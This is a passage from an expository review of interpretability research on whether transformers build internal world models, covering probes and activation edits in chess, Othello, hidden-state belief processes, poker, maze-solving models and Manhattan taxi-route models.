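Balogh and Jelasity's probes read only the last layer, so their result is compatible with Karvonen's edits. Karvonen's edits had almost no effect at that layer, but the same edits worked in the middle layers. The network may have finished using the board by the last layer. Unrelated directions in a 768-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular by default, so the measurement shows no special link at the last layer but gives little information about earlier ones.

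Another of their findings, which is harder to dismiss, came from testing the models against an opponent that aimed to confuse the board probe. In the models trained on large datasets to predict the next token, more than 80% of the illegal moves were also illegal on the board that the probe read. These models made illegal moves even though the correct position was still readable. A good probe result therefore does not guarantee legal play, even when the model uses the board most of the time.

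*Chess-World-Model* (2026) uses ten million chess games to compare how well different network architectures track the exact position. It trains the networks directly on the board, so it does not show what a model learns from moves alone.

### Finding the board without labels

A probe finds only what the researcher has labelled. Sparse autoencoders offer a way to look for features without labels. They rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

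x ≈ f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + b.

Each d is a direction, each f is its strength for the current input, and most strengths are zero. In ordinary language models, the dictionary is hard to evaluate because nobody has a list of the features it should contain. Board games provide such a list, so Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained over 500 autoencoders on a chess model and as many on Othello-GPT, and compared the autoencoders' features with the true boards.

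They used two scores, coverage and reconstruction. For coverage, they took each fact about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", found the single feature that matched it best, and averaged the F1 scores of those matches. For reconstruction, they kept the features that were right at least 95% of the time when active, and predicted a piece on a square whenever any of the features for that piece and square was active.

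| Score and game | Linear probe | Autoencoder, trained model | Autoencoder, untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Reconstruction, chess | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Reconstruction, Othello | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The two scores can differ when several features split one fact about the board between them. Suppose a feature is active only when there is a knight on f3, but misses two-thirds of such positions. Its F1 score is only 0.5. If two other features catch the remaining positions, the three together identify the knight perfectly. The autoencoders seem to have split many facts about the board in roughly this way. If so, switching off one feature might not remove the piece from the model's representation of the board, although Karvonen and colleagues measured only how well the features describe the board.

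The probes scored better, as expected, because they were trained on the labels. Their scores still show that the activations contain information about the board that the autoencoders did not capture. But the autoencoders found features that nobody had trained them to find, such as one that responds when a rook threatens a queen anywhere on the board. Comparison with the known boards also showed that larger dictionaries recovered more of the board than smaller ones, a difference the usual measures did not detect.

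### Belief states

When the input does not determine the state, the best a model can do is keep track of how likely each possibility is. A belief state is a probability distribution over the hidden states, given everything observed so far. If η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, then after the observation x it becomes

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1).

The entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i produces x and moves to state j. Multiplying by 1, a column of ones, adds up the results, and dividing by that total makes the new probabilities sum to one.

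As an example, someone tosses one of two coins. Coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 20%. After each toss there is a 10% chance that the person secretly swaps the coins. Coin A then lands heads and stays in use with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The other entries follow in the same way:

| Current coin | Heads, then A | Heads, then B | Tails, then A | Tails, then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
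| **A** | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| **B** | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.72 |

An observer who starts with the belief (0.5, 0.5) and sees heads gets (0.37, 0.13). Dividing by the sum, 0.5, gives (0.74, 0.26), so coin A is now more likely. If tails comes next, the same calculation gives (0.154, 0.202), or about (0.43, 0.57) after division. If tails had come first and heads second, the belief would have been (0.57, 0.43). Counting heads and tails is therefore not enough, because recent tosses are better evidence about the current coin than earlier ones.

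Beliefs also have a geometry. With two hidden states, every belief is a point on a line segment whose ends represent certainty. With three states, the beliefs lie in a triangle, and with four, in a tetrahedron.

### Reading beliefs from the residual stream

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether a transformer's activations have the same geometry as an ideal observer's beliefs about a hidden process. They trained a transformer on sequences from a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. The ideal observer's beliefs are the probabilities it assigns to the three states, and plotting them in a triangle produces a fractal. A linear map from the 64 numbers of the final residual stream to the three probabilities reproduced the fractal closely.

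A flexible enough fit might produce almost any shape, so they checked for this. The pattern appeared gradually during training, and a map fitted to a fifth of the data also worked on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

In the coin example, only the belief (0.74, 0.26) gives heads a probability of 0.644. Different beliefs in Mess3 also lead to different predictions for the next token, so Mess3 alone cannot rule out that the fractal in the last layer is just the model's output in another form. Such a representation would not count as "emergent" under the definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg.

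Their second process avoids this problem. It produces two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was. But the model needs the first bit to predict the third, so it has to retain information that does not affect its prediction of the second.

An ideal observer of this process can hold 36 different beliefs, because it also has to work out where each group of three begins. Distances between these beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between the model's representations, while distances between next-token predictions explained only 31%. Shai and colleagues could not read the beliefs from any single layer and had to combine the activations of all layers, so an edit to a belief might also have to act on all of them.

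They also point to a hand-built transformer that predicts this process perfectly without storing the beliefs linearly. The task therefore does not require a linear arrangement, but training evidently favours one. They say they did not test whether the model uses the beliefs to carry out Bayesian updates.

### Larger processes and natural text

A transformer cannot update a belief token by token in a single layer, for the same reason that Othello-GPT cannot update a board move by move. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that attention heads get around this by carrying out a partial version of the Bayesian update on many earlier tokens in parallel. Equations adapted to this restriction predicted both the attention patterns and the shapes in the activations. This is evidence about how the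 model builds the representation, which a probe alone does not provide.

The number of possible states also grows quickly when a process has several parts. Five independent parts with three dimensions each have 3⁵ = 243 joint dimensions, so a normalised belief over them has 242 free dimensions. Tracking each part separately takes only 5 × 2 = 10. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on tokens that each combined the outputs of five such parts. The data did not mark the division, but the activations came to occupy about ten dimensions, with the parts in perpendicular subspaces. Even when the parts were not fully independent, the model first learned to separate them, which made its predictions somewhat less accurate.

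This arrangement should suit editing, because a change within one subspace would not alter the readings from the other four, but the evidence so far covers only the geometry, not the effects of edits.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, hid a variable in text closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote 400,000 short texts while he steered it along one of eight unrelated feature directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and about every 20 tokens the active direction changed to one of its neighbours. He then trained a smaller model on the texts and looked in its activations for the hidden variable, which was the direction active at that point in the text.

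A linear probe explained 49% of the variation in the ideal observer's beliefs and identified the correct state 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer, which had full knowledge of the writing model. Most of this success did not depend on learning the ring, since a control model trained on texts that jumped between any two states reached 41%. The model's advantage over the control was absent before the first change of state, where knowing the ring cannot help, as one would expect if the model had learned how the states follow each other. The eight states also lay in ring order in one plane of the activations, and this order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. Jerpelea did not report changing the represented state to see whether the text would change too.

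### An edit to a hidden state

In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) intervened on small transformers trained on a process with four hidden states and six tokens. Each token gave strong evidence about the state in an easy version of the process and very little in a hard version. X grouped the activations into four clusters, matched these to the hidden states, and replaced the activation at one position with the average of a chosen cluster. The model's output should then match the token probabilities for that cluster's state. The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, so lower is better.

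| Version | No edit | Average for the chosen state | Average for a wrong state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
| Medium | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
| Hard | 0.0393 | 0.0223 | 0.0228 |

In the easy and medium versions, the edit worked only when it used the average activation for the right state. In the hard version, the average for the wrong state worked just as well, so the improvement didn't depend on which state the edit imposed. Even the successful edits left a sizeable error. One likely reason is that the target assumes certainty about the state, while an average over ordinary activations still includes the model's usual uncertainty.

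These edits are a limited test of whether the model uses its representation of the state. They replace the whole activation vector, including anything it contains besides the state. They also appear to act on the output of the second layer, which is the last, so a change there determines the next prediction almost directly. X did not test whether the model would carry the altered belief forward to later tokens.

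A control in the experiment also weakens many claims based on reading a network's activations. Linear probes recovered the beliefs about as well from untrained networks as from trained ones, and a probe that saw only the last four tokens often did better than either. The process has such a short memory that recent tokens nearly determine the belief. This objection applies less to Shai and colleagues' results, because their fractal formed only during training.

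### Poker

In Texas Hold'em poker, each player has private cards, shares the cards on the table with everyone else, and must judge what the opponents might hold. Kamel and colleagues trained a GPT-2-sized model on more than two million six-player hands. They generated the hands with a program because complete records of real ones are scarce. The simulated players based their decisions on estimates of their chance of winning, and they varied in how willing they were to raise or bluff.

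The first probes classified the player's hand by category, such as a pair or three of a kind. A linear probe was right about 80% of the time, and a nonlinear probe with a hidden layer about 98%. The player's own cards and those on the table fully determine the category, so the model doesn't have to estimate anything uncertain. The nonlinear probe may also have computed the category itself from cards preserved in the activations, especially as it did well from the earliest layer on. Kamel and colleagues report no comparison with an untrained network, so this possibility remains open.

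In the second test, which did involve hidden information, they masked every private card except one player's and trained a nonlinear probe to predict that player's chance of winning. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with estimates from simulated games, which means they explained about 35% of the variation in those estimates. Part of this could again come from the player's visible cards, since a pair of aces is strong whatever the others hold. The chance of winning is also a single number, so predicting it does not show whether the model has a belief state, which in poker would represent how likely each opponent is to hold particular cards.

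Kamel and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for expecting beliefs to be linearly readable. The probability of any future event is a weighted sum of the probabilities in the belief, just as the chance of heads in the coin example is 0.8 times the probability of coin A plus 0.2 times that of coin B. Predictions are therefore linear in the belief, but the belief need not be linear in the activations, and in the hand-built transformer it is not.

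The poker paper describes edits along probe directions as part of its research programme but reports no results from any. One such edit would raise the model's estimate of a player's chance of winning while leaving the cards in the input unchanged. If the model uses that estimate, it should then predict more raises and fewer folds for that player. Until someone tries this, the poker work is evidence only that the estimate can be read from the model. The chess evidence is stronger because Karvonen both read the model's representation of the players' strength and changed it.

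## Adding and removing passages in a model that solves mazes

The game models in the earlier sections must work out or estimate a situation that their input does not spell out. A transformer that solves mazes instead receives the whole maze in its prompt, as a list of the passages between neighbouring cells, followed by the start and the goal. It then writes the path, one cell per token. It could in principle search the list again at every step, so researchers have examined whether it first assembles the list into an internal map, and whether adding or removing a passage on that map changes the path.

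A maze with nine cells shows the task:

```
A---B   C
|       |
D   E   F
|   |   |
G---H---I
```

The prompt lists the eight passages in random order, perhaps D–G first, then C–F, then A–B, and names A as the start and C as the goal. The only path is A, D, G, H, I, F, C. Each cell has its own token, and nothing in the vocabulary indicates that D lies below A.

A map of the passages barely meets Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of "learned". A weighted sum of the tokens can count the passages at each cell but cannot determine which cells they join, because that depends on pairs of tokens. However, pairing two tokens from the same entry takes far less computation than working out an Othello board.

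Large multimodal models solve mazes differently from the small models in this section, which write the path immediately, so any map has to be in their activations. According to *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 96% of a set of maze images by turning each image into a text grid and then trying out paths in writing, step by step.

### Reading the maze from a single token

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) studied two models in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*. The larger one has 12 layers and was trained on mazes with forks, while the smaller one was trained only on mazes without forks. On new 6×6 mazes with forks, the larger model wrote exactly the right path 82.4% of the time. It reached the goal in 99.2% of the mazes, but only 84.0% of its paths avoided crossing walls, so in at least 15% of the mazes it reached the goal by crossing a wall.

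The researchers trained linear probes on the activations at the marker that opens the path. This marker is the last token of the prompt, so its activations can include information from the entire list. A separate probe for each side of each cell predicted whether that side was a wall. For the larger model, the probes worked best at the second layer, where they were right more than 90% of the time using a single vector of 256 numbers. Some of these predictions are easy because the outer walls never change, but in a 6×6 maze without loops where every cell is reachable, guessing "wall" along the outside and "open" everywhere else would be right only 65% of the time.

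The probes and the model's solutions improved fastest at the same points in training. The smaller model never developed a clear linear map, but one of its attention heads mostly attends to cells one step away through an open passage, which would help it follow a corridor. Ivanitskiy and colleagues compared many models and found that some solved mazes well without a map that linear probes could read, although the best models had one. They call the evidence that the map affects the path suggestive but incomplete. Attempts to edit the map along probe directions had not worked.

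### How the model gathers each passage

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) returned to the problem in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, with better models and a different way of finding directions. Their two main models, Stan and Terry, each have six layers and about 19 million parameters. Stan solved 96.6% of mazes and Terry 94.3%. Stan encodes token order with a separate learned vector for each position in the sequence, while Terry uses rotary embeddings, which make attention depend on how far apart two tokens are.

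Each passage takes up four tokens in the prompt: a cell, an arrow, the neighbouring cell and a semicolon. At each semicolon, some attention heads in the first layer attend to the token one or three positions back, where the two cells are. Three of Stan's eight heads do this, and all four of Terry's.

Stan's heads divide the cells between them like the squares of a chessboard. One head mostly copies the light squares (A, C, E, G and I in the small maze), and the other two mostly copy the dark ones. Neighbouring cells always have opposite colours, so for the passage D–G, one head copies G and another copies D, and the semicolon then holds both ends of the passage. Stan's map-building also depends partly on where a passage appears in the sequence, because after about the hundredth token these heads instead attend five and seven tokens back, to the cells of the previous passage.

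### Matching features to passages

A model may not organise its information the way a researcher would expect. For example, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, found that a transformer trained on Sudoku solutions organises the board by rows, columns and boxes instead of by single cells. To avoid choosing a format in advance, Spies and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which researchers had evaluated on board games, on the residual stream after the first layer. Replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction did not change the models' behaviour, so the reconstruction kept most of the information that the models used.

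Spies and colleagues next looked for the features that stand for each passage. Comparing mazes with and without a given passage worked only sometimes, because other features changed too, including some related to the path. They instead trained a decision tree for each passage to predict whether it came just before a semicolon, using the features active at that semicolon. Each tree was trained on 10,000 examples, half of them with the passage.

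In Terry, a single feature was enough to identify each passage almost perfectly. In Stan, it took two features, one specific to the passage and a generic one that appeared with all passages. A second autoencoder trained on Stan produced the same pattern. This pattern may explain why edits with probe directions had failed in models with learned positions, since a single direction fitted to the labels would also disturb the generic feature.

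The attention heads and the autoencoder provide two independent descriptions of the map, so Spies and colleagues checked whether they agree. From the heads, the vector for a passage should be

Σ a(h, c) · W(h) · t(c),

added up over the heads h and the two cells c. Here t(c) is the cell's initial vector, a(h, c) is how strongly the head attends to it, and W(h) is the matrix through which the head passes it. From the autoencoder, they took the direction of the specific feature minus 0.6 times that of the generic one. In Stan, the two vectors closely matched. They had chosen the factor 0.6 to make the match as good as possible, but a single number leaves little room for forcing agreement across all the passages.

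They also tested the link between the heads and the autoencoder's features by intervention. At the semicolon after a passage, they replaced a head's output with its average over 500 examples without that passage, and this weakened the feature for the passage. In Stan, the features that depended on each head followed the same chessboard pattern. In Terry, the heads also affected the features, but the features were not clearly divided among them.

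### Switching a passage on or off

To add a passage, Spies and colleagues ran the model on an ordinary prompt, stopped after the first layer, and turned on the passage's feature at every semicolon. The new passage has no semicolon of its own, so they used those of the other passages. They set the feature to the highest value they had seen it take, which usually worked better than using the same fixed value for every feature. The remaining layers then ran on the altered activations, and the model wrote its path.

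In the small maze, adding B–C should shorten the path from six steps to two, going from A to B to C. Of the four missing passages, only B–C makes a useful test. Opening E–F, for instance, creates a second path of six steps, so a model that ignored the edit would still give a shortest path. In one published example, switching on Terry's feature 250, which represents a passage between two neighbouring cells, made the model take a new path through that passage.

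Removing a passage means setting its feature to zero at every semicolon. The training mazes contain no loops, so closing G–H in the small maze would leave no path from A to C. The prompt for this test therefore has to include an extra passage, such as B–C, so that the model answers A, B, C. With the B–C feature set to zero, the model should return to the six-step path.

Spies and colleagues tried each edit on 200 mazes per passage and scored it on those the model had solved correctly beforehand. Adding passages worked better than removing them, though the evidence that adding is easier comes only from Terry. In Stan, adding succeeded in 35% of cases and removing never did, but Stan could not handle the prompts with the extra passage even before the edit, so its result is weak evidence about removal.

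### More passages than in training

Stan's 35% is more interesting because Stan failed on the longer prompts. An extra passage adds four tokens to the list and moves everything after it four places along, into positions for which Stan had not learned useful vectors. Of the models Spies and colleagues trained, only those with rotary embeddings could solve any mazes with longer lists than those in training.

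An edit adds the passage without lengthening the prompt. Stan could then sometimes find the right path through a maze with more passages than any it had encountered, even though it failed when the prompt described the same maze. The later layers can evidently use a larger map than the input stage can build. A test based only on prompts would have suggested that Stan could not handle such mazes. But the edits failed in about two-thirds of cases.

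### Why adding can work when removing fails

Spies and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on signs that a passage exists than on the absence of such signs. A more specific possibility is that information about a passage reaches the later layers through both the feature at the semicolon and the original cell tokens, which the edit leaves in place and later attention heads can still read.

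*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains the logic with two simple circuits. In an OR circuit, the output is on if either of two components is on, so turning on one is enough, but turning off one changes nothing while the other stays on. In an AND circuit, both components have to be on, so turning off one is enough and turning on one does nothing. Applied to the maze, with the feature and a second source as the two components, this gives:

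| Edit | Feature | Second source | Passage under OR | Passage under AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add B–C | on | off | open | closed |
| Remove B–C | off | on | open | closed |

Terry's results fit the OR column better. Real components are not simple switches, though, and nobody has identified the second source in Terry.

Work on a related task makes the second route plausible. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained models of GPT-2 Small's size on walks through a 4×4 grid, written as cell names and compass directions. One model learned to continue random walks. Two others learned to read a walk and write the shortest path between two cells. Baumgartner and colleagues then set the activations at all earlier direction tokens to zero, one layer at a time. On loops of four to twelve steps, the random-walk model failed almost completely when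 they did this in the early layers, but made no mistakes when they did it at the eighth layer or later. By then, the model had a map and no longer needed the direction tokens. The shortest-path models depended on those tokens throughout all 12 layers.

Terry also learned to write shortest paths. If it too keeps reading its input, then after an edit to the map following the first layer, the original information about the maze is still available in the input. The comparison is only suggestive, because the prompts differ and zeroing activations can itself disrupt the model. A direct test would switch off a passage's feature in Terry and also stop the later layers from reading the passage's two cell tokens. If the model then took the detour, it would show that those tokens were a second source of information about the passage.

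Removal also puts the model in an unfamiliar state. The list mentions only open passages, so the model has no reason to learn a "closed" feature that researchers could switch on instead. Setting the feature to zero leaves a semicolon that follows no passage, which never happens in training. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared removal with replacement in BERT, an older language model, using the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. They scored each edit on completeness (C), how fully it changed the intended property, and selectivity (S), how little it changed another one, and combined the two as

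R = 2CS / (C + S).

An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective but has a completeness of zero, so its R is zero. At every layer, methods that replaced singular with plural, or the reverse, scored higher than methods that tried to erase grammatical number. In the maze, researchers could imitate a replacement by overwriting the unwanted passage with a copy of another passage already on the list.

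Some removals work. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes a network trained by reinforcement learning to walk to a piece of cheese. Subtracting the difference between its activations at one layer with and without the cheese made it ignore the cheese. This edit removes everything that differs between the two runs at that layer, not just one feature, so fewer copies of the information about the cheese survive. The edit worked in other mazes only when their cheese was within about two tiles of the original spot.

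Erasing single features has also proved unreliable in an ordinary language model. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, found that switching off one autoencoder feature in Google's Gemma 3 rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was connected with. They attribute this to split features and to copies of the information at other token positions, both familiar from the game models. They therefore relied on adding and subtracting feature directions at high strength. As a control, they did the same with 50 random directions at each layer. At the earliest of the three layers they tested, 36 of the 50 changed the text consistently enough to pass their threshold for real features, although most of these effects were hard to classify.

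A visible change after an addition or removal is therefore weak evidence unless researchers predicted that particular change. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), removing looks easier than adding, but a removal counted as successful if the old answer disappeared. Random sets of features suppressed a language model's original answer 74 to 88% of the time in most subject areas, but almost never produced the intended new one. In the maze, the model has to abandon A, B, C and also find the six-step detour, so damage alone would rarely produce a successful removal. For the same reason, Terry's successful additions are good evidence that later layers can use the feature as a passage, while its failed removals do not show that those layers ignore it.

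## Whether faulty taxi routes through Manhattan mean a faulty internal map

Unlike a maze model, which receives its maze in the prompt, a model trained on taxi directions has to learn the streets from many separate rides and store them in its weights. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained several such models and concluded from errors in their output that the models were very far from recovering the street map of Manhattan. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of one of these models and found an accurate map, which the model did not always use reliably.

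### Nearly perfect directions

Vafa and colleagues took the pickup and drop-off points of real New York taxi rides and represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each street runs one way from one intersection to another, in one of eight compass directions, so a two-way street counts twice. Each ride in the training data consists of the origin, the destination, the direction of every move, and an end token.

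They generated three kinds of route. The first was the shortest path between two points. The second was a "noisy" shortest path, which they computed after adding random delays to the streets, as if from traffic. The third was a random walk, in which every turn was random and the destination was wherever the walk stopped.

| Training routes | Rides | Tokens | Model parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 120 million | 89 million |
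| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 1.7 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Random walks | 91 million | 4.7 billion | 1.5 billion |

All three models did very well by the usual measures. Between 96 and 99% of their routes for new pairs of origin and destination were valid, and 97% of those from the shortest-path model were the shortest possible. Their most probable next turn was legal at almost every point in a ride. Linear probes on the last layer identified the current intersection 91 to 99% of the time, compared with 10% for an untrained network.

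### Finite automata and next-token accuracy

The cart on its strip is a finite automaton, meaning that it has a finite number of states (five squares and two directions make ten) and a rule that gives the next state for each token. An impossible token, such as a step off the end, leads to a reject state with no way out. In the taxi data, a state combines the current intersection with the destination, because a ride may end only at its destination, and there are about 21 million states.

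Vafa and colleagues say that a model recovers an automaton if, after every valid sequence, it accepts exactly the continuations that the automaton allows. They prove that a model does this if it always accepts exactly the legal next tokens. However, a model can have nearly perfect next-token accuracy and still be far from recovering the automaton.

Their example is a variant of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to play in a full column, so a model that ignores the game and gives each column a probability of one in seven is right whenever no column is full. On a board with 1,000 rows, its next moves are valid in more than 99% of states, even though it has no information about the board.

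The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about automata, suggests a better test. It implies that for any two different states of a minimal automaton, some continuation is valid from one and not from the other. That continuation may be long, so a test that checks only the next move can miss the difference. When the cart faces right, it can step or turn from both square 1 and square 2, but it can take four steps in a row only from square 1. Vafa and colleagues show two Connect-4 boards that can be distinguished only by continuations of at least four moves, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves are valid on both.

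### The compression and distinction tests

Vafa and colleagues count a model as accepting a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 1%. Their compression test compares two routes of equal length that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. They sample 30 complete continuations after the first route and check whether the model also accepts them after the second. The model should accept them all because both routes lead to the same state, so the pair fails if it rejects even one token.

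The distinction test takes routes s₁ and s₂ that lead to different states, q₁ and q₂. Let B be the minimal continuations that are valid from q₁ but not from q₂, meaning that they first become invalid from q₂ at their last token. Let B′ be the minimal continuations that the model accepts after s₁ but not after s₂. Then

recall = the share of B that the model accepts after s₁ and rejects after s₂,

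precision = the share of B′ that is in fact valid from q₁ and invalid from q₂.

The Connect-4 guesser has a recall of zero, since its answers never depend on the board. Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to the taxi models and to Li and colleagues' two Othello models:

| Model | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
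| Taxi, noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The taxi model trained on random walks distinguishes different states almost perfectly, but half the time it fails to treat two routes to the same state alike. The model passes every time when the test covers only the next token, so its errors appear further along. The results also depend on the probability a token needs to count as accepted by the model. Lowering this threshold from 1% to one in a million raises compression, the rate at which the model treats routes to the same state alike, to 0.99, but the model then accepts so many continuations that its distinction recall falls to 0.11.

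In Othello, the tests agree with the evidence from edits. The model trained on random games passes both tests, and its moves changed correctly when researchers flipped a disc. The championship model usually makes legal moves in ordinary games but fails once the games become unusual. When random legal moves replaced 10% of its own, it completed 5% of games without an illegal move, compared with 97% for the model trained on random games.

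Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models from 2024 on puzzles about three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating arrangements that the statements so far allow. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but its compression score was 0.21, and the best score, from Qwen 1.5 110B, was 0.53. This version of the test relies on written answers because the researchers could not see the models' token probabilities. The scores show that the models judged equivalent sets of statements inconsistently, which could come from faulty reasoning or from a faulty representation of the seats.

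### Impossible streets and detours

To show what the errors look like, Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by each model's routes. They generated 6,400 routes between random intersections and followed them one at a time. As long as a turn was legal, their algorithm drew the real street. When a turn did not exist, it added a street in that direction, choosing the one that made the longest stretch of the remaining route valid.

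The map for the random-walk model contains streets that should run north-west but lead east, and streets that could only exist as flyovers above others. Vafa and colleagues also randomly changed turns in correct routes until errors were as frequent as in the model's routes. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors are not like random copying mistakes. But the model could still have the right map and lose track of its position on it. It could then continue with turns that are correct for another part of the city, and the algorithm would have to draw impossible streets to fit them.

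The practical consequences appear when the taxi has to take detours. At each move, the researchers had a fixed probability of replacing the model's choice with a random legal turn that still allowed the taxi to reach its destination in time. The table gives the percentage of valid routes.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
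| Noisy shortest paths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

When the researchers instead forced the legal turn that the model considered least likely, the random-walk model's success rate fell to 51% at a detour rate of 75%. Vafa and colleagues attribute this fragility to incoherent world models. Even rare detours cause many failures in the two shortest-path models, while the random-walk model handles detours well until they make up most of the ride.

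### Moving the taxi to another intersection

Beckmann and colleagues studied the large random-walk model, which has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers. For each intersection v, they computed a difference-in-means direction,

u_v = c_v − c̄,

where c_v is the average activation when the taxi is at v, and c̄ is the overall average. At layer 18, comparing an activation with these averages identified the current intersection at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. The directions also reflect geography. A linear function fitted on some intersections predicted the latitude and longitude of others almost perfectly (R² = 0.988), compared with about 0.5 for an untrained network.

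These results alone would not refute Vafa and colleagues, who had already reported that a probe could read the taxi's position from this model. Beckmann and colleagues therefore tested whether the model uses the position, with an edit they call teleportation. They chose a destination D and two intersections, X and T, that are each one move away from it in different directions. Suppose X is south of D and T is east of it. A taxi at X has to go north, and a taxi at T has to go west. The prompt gives the taxi one move, which takes it to X. At that move's token, they changed the activation at layer 11:

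h ← h + αu_T − βu_X, with α = β = 1.5.

If the model uses the represented position, it should now go west. In 93.0% of 200 such scenes, its most probable next move was the one from T to D. This never happened without the edit, and it happened in 8.0% of scenes when the edit used the directions of random intersections instead. Beckmann and colleagues had chosen the edit strength on these same scenes, but the effect held up in a test on all 24,877 suitable scenes. For 94.0% of the intersections they could test, the edit worked in more than half the scenes.

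The edit needs only one layer, whereas Othello edits had to cover several. One likely reason is that the prompt contains a single move, so the model has little other evidence of where the taxi is. On longer rides, the model relies heavily on the positions it represented at earlier tokens. When Beckmann and colleagues removed this information from rides of about 30 moves, they could read the current intersection only 14.8% of the time instead of 99.8%. Keeping it for the last six moves raised the figure to 91.7%. Teleporting a taxi mid-ride would therefore probably require edits at several tokens.

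### Streets and a compass

A model could represent every intersection without representing which ones the streets connect. Beckmann and colleagues first checked whether an intersection's direction in activation space encodes the legal moves from that intersection. They passed the average activation for each intersection at layer 31 through the model's final step. For 99.4% of intersections, the moves with a probability above 1% were exactly the legal ones.

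They then tested whether the model represents where each street leads. In the steering test, they added an intersection's direction to an otherwise averaged prompt, gave the model a move, and measured which of the 4,516 intersection directions grew most at the next token. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. In the probing test, they trained one linear probe for each compass direction to predict the next intersection from the activations during ordinary rides. The probes were right 89.2% of the time for starting intersections left out of their training, compared with 0.03% when the researchers shuffled the labels.

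The two tests sometimes give conflicting results. When Beckmann and colleagues trained a smaller random-walk model, its top-five score on the steering test fell from 59.3% to 32.2% over the later part of training, while its probing score rose from 72.4% to 82.6%. They trust the probing test more, partly because its scores rise as they would expect in an improving model, but favoring it for that reason makes it a less independent check. The probing test also shows only that the connections are readable, while the steering test shows that the model itself can produce the next intersection from a position and a move.

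Knowing the streets does not tell a taxi which one to take. For this the model has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a plane in the activations in which the angle gives the direction of the destination. To find it, they sorted rides into 16 groups by this direction and averaged the activations in each group. If μ_b is the average for group b, after centring, and θ_b its direction, the axes of the plane are

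v_cos = Σ cos(θ_b) μ_b and v_sin = Σ sin(θ_b) μ_b.

When they set the compass to a chosen direction, the taxi's course over the next 12 moves typically deviated from it by 18.1 degrees. When they removed the plane, over 99% of moves remained legal, but the taxi's success rate in reaching destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%. Removing a random plane had no effect. The model therefore handles two tasks separately, using the represented intersection to determine which moves are legal and the compass to favour those that lead towards the destination.

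Because the model learned from random walks, its routes wander. Beckmann and colleagues found one direction at layer 16 that controls how much they wander. Steering against it at every move shortened the average successful route from 3.7 to 1.3 times the shortest possible length, while the share of rides ending at the destination fell only from 94.7% to 88.6%.

### How an accurate map can produce illegal turns

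The 4,516 intersection directions lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so many of them overlap, which is called superposition. On average, an intersection's direction is only 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour's. To see why this matters, suppose intersection A has the direction (1, 0) and B has the direction (0.67, 0.74), about 48 degrees away. The taxi is at A, and the activation consists of a signal along A plus the noise (0, 3). Each intersection's strength is how far the activation extends along its direction.

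| Signal along A | Activation | Strength of A | Strength of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (10, 3) | 10 | 8.9 |
| 4 | (4, 3) | 4 | 4.9 |

The same noise leaves A ahead when the signal is strong but puts B ahead when it is weak. The model then favours moves that are legal at B, even though its map has not changed.

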